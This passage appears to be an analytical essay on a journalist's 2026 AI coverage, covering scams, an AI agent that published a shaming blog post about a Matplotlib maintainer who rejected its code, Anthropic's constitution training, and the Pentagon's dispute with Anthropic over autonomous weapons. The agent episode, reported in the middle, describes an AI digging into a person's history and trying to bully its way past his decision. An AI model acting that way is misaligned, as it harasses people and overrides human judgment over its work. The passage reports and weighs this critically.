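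### The dangers Sullivan reports as present

Sullivan stressed the danger of misuse in his November 2023 newsletter. That danger would remain even if LeCun were right about language models, because someone with a destructive plan does not need an AI that can plan. LeCun accepts that people will abuse AI, but at VivaTech he dismissed doomsday security scenarios, saying that email had brought spam and scams and that people had fixed those too. That comparison is reassuring only if the worst misuse of AI is about as harmful as spam and leaves as much time to respond.

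Several of Sullivan's headlines in the QOSHE index are about ordinary harms, such as scammers using face-swapping video, chatbots posing as doctors or lawyers, and the difficulty of keeping children away from adult content. Three other articles from early 2026 are about AI that acts with less human direction, which is closer to Hinton's concerns.

In February an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain Matplotlib, rejected the code because the project did not take contributions from AI agents. The agent then looked into Shambaugh's coding history and personal information and published a blog post that accused him of gatekeeping and speculated that he felt threatened by AI.

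Sullivan found this partly funny. In Fast Company's *An AI agent just tried to shame a software engineer*, he remarked that the agent has a blog, "because why not". But he reported that Shambaugh saw "a potentially dangerous new twist in AI's evolution" and considered the post an attempt by the agent to bully its way into the software. Shambaugh knew of no earlier case in real-world use of this kind of "misaligned behavior", meaning behavior that conflicts with what people want from a system. Sullivan attributed the alarm to Shambaugh and did not play it down.

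Gizmodo's writer was more skeptical, agreeing that Shambaugh had reason to be annoyed but calling the post, though bad, a feeble attempt at a smear. The writer advised readers to assume for now that stories that make AI sound malevolent or uncannily autonomous might be exaggerations, and noted that Anthropic benefits from its image as humanity's protector against its own product.

The advice is sensible, but the most important question is who decided on the attack. If the agent's owner told it to attack Shambaugh, this was harassment with a new tool. If the agent came up with the idea itself, it dealt with an obstacle in a way nobody asked for, which is a small example of what Hinton fears. In either case the harm was minor, and an insulting blog post is far from a takeover.

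Sullivan approached the problem of controlling AI more directly in January, when he devoted a newsletter to Amanda Askell of Anthropic. Askell and Joe Carlsmith, whom the headline omits, led the writing of the company's new "constitution". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as a detailed account of Anthropic's intentions for the values and behavior of its model Claude.

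In Sullivan's *A Q&A with Amanda Askell*, Askell explains how Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution. Claude produces practice material, such as situations where the constitution might be relevant, and thinks through what the constitution would recommend. Anthropic also prompts Claude to reason about which responses fit the constitution. The company then uses reinforcement learning to reward those responses and move Claude's behavior toward them.

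Anthropic revised the constitution as its models became more capable, to prevent deception and harm. The project is one answer to Hinton, since it is meant to give a machine good values before the machine is too capable to correct. An obvious limitation is that the model whose values are in question also writes the practice material and helps to judge the answers. When Sullivan asks Askell about training, he treats the danger as an engineering problem that a company can work on, a calmer approach than asking whether humanity will survive.

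He was much more opinionated about weapons. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon barred the military from using Claude to control autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use it for "all lawful purposes", and reportedly gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to comply. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its models without guardrails. He also threatened to declare the models a "supply chain risk", which would direct government suppliers to stop using them.

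Amodei refused, arguing that the military relies on human judgment to avoid violating people's rights, and that if AI makes the decisions, no human will be there to object. Sullivan wrote that "Amodei is right" in Fast Company's *Anthropic’s autonomous weapons stance could prove out of step with modern war* (2026) and called the company's stand "laudable". He also thought Amodei had a strong case because the government had agreed to the terms.

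But Sullivan doubted the position would last. Drone swarms, hypersonic missiles and electronic warfare leave less and less time to respond, and military leaders often say the side with the shorter "kill chain", the series of decisions that leads to destroying a target, will win. He concluded that the United States might increasingly have to remove humans from these decisions to keep up with its adversaries.

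This is the most serious danger in the three articles, and it differs from the one Hinton describes. The weapons might do exactly what their commanders ordered. People would deliberately give up control because they feared a rival would do it first. The signatories of the pause letter had objected to the same kind of pressure among AI labs.

Anthropic's position also fit modern war better than the headline suggests. The company accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but objected that today's AI is not reliable enough to run them. More reliable AI could resolve that objection, but would not address Amodei's point about having a human there to refuse an order.

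The Defense Department later blacklisted Anthropic. Sullivan followed the dispute through March, reporting that top researchers and major technology companies were backing the company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, and the headline on Sullivan's article about it said the deal "once again" called Altman's credibility into question.
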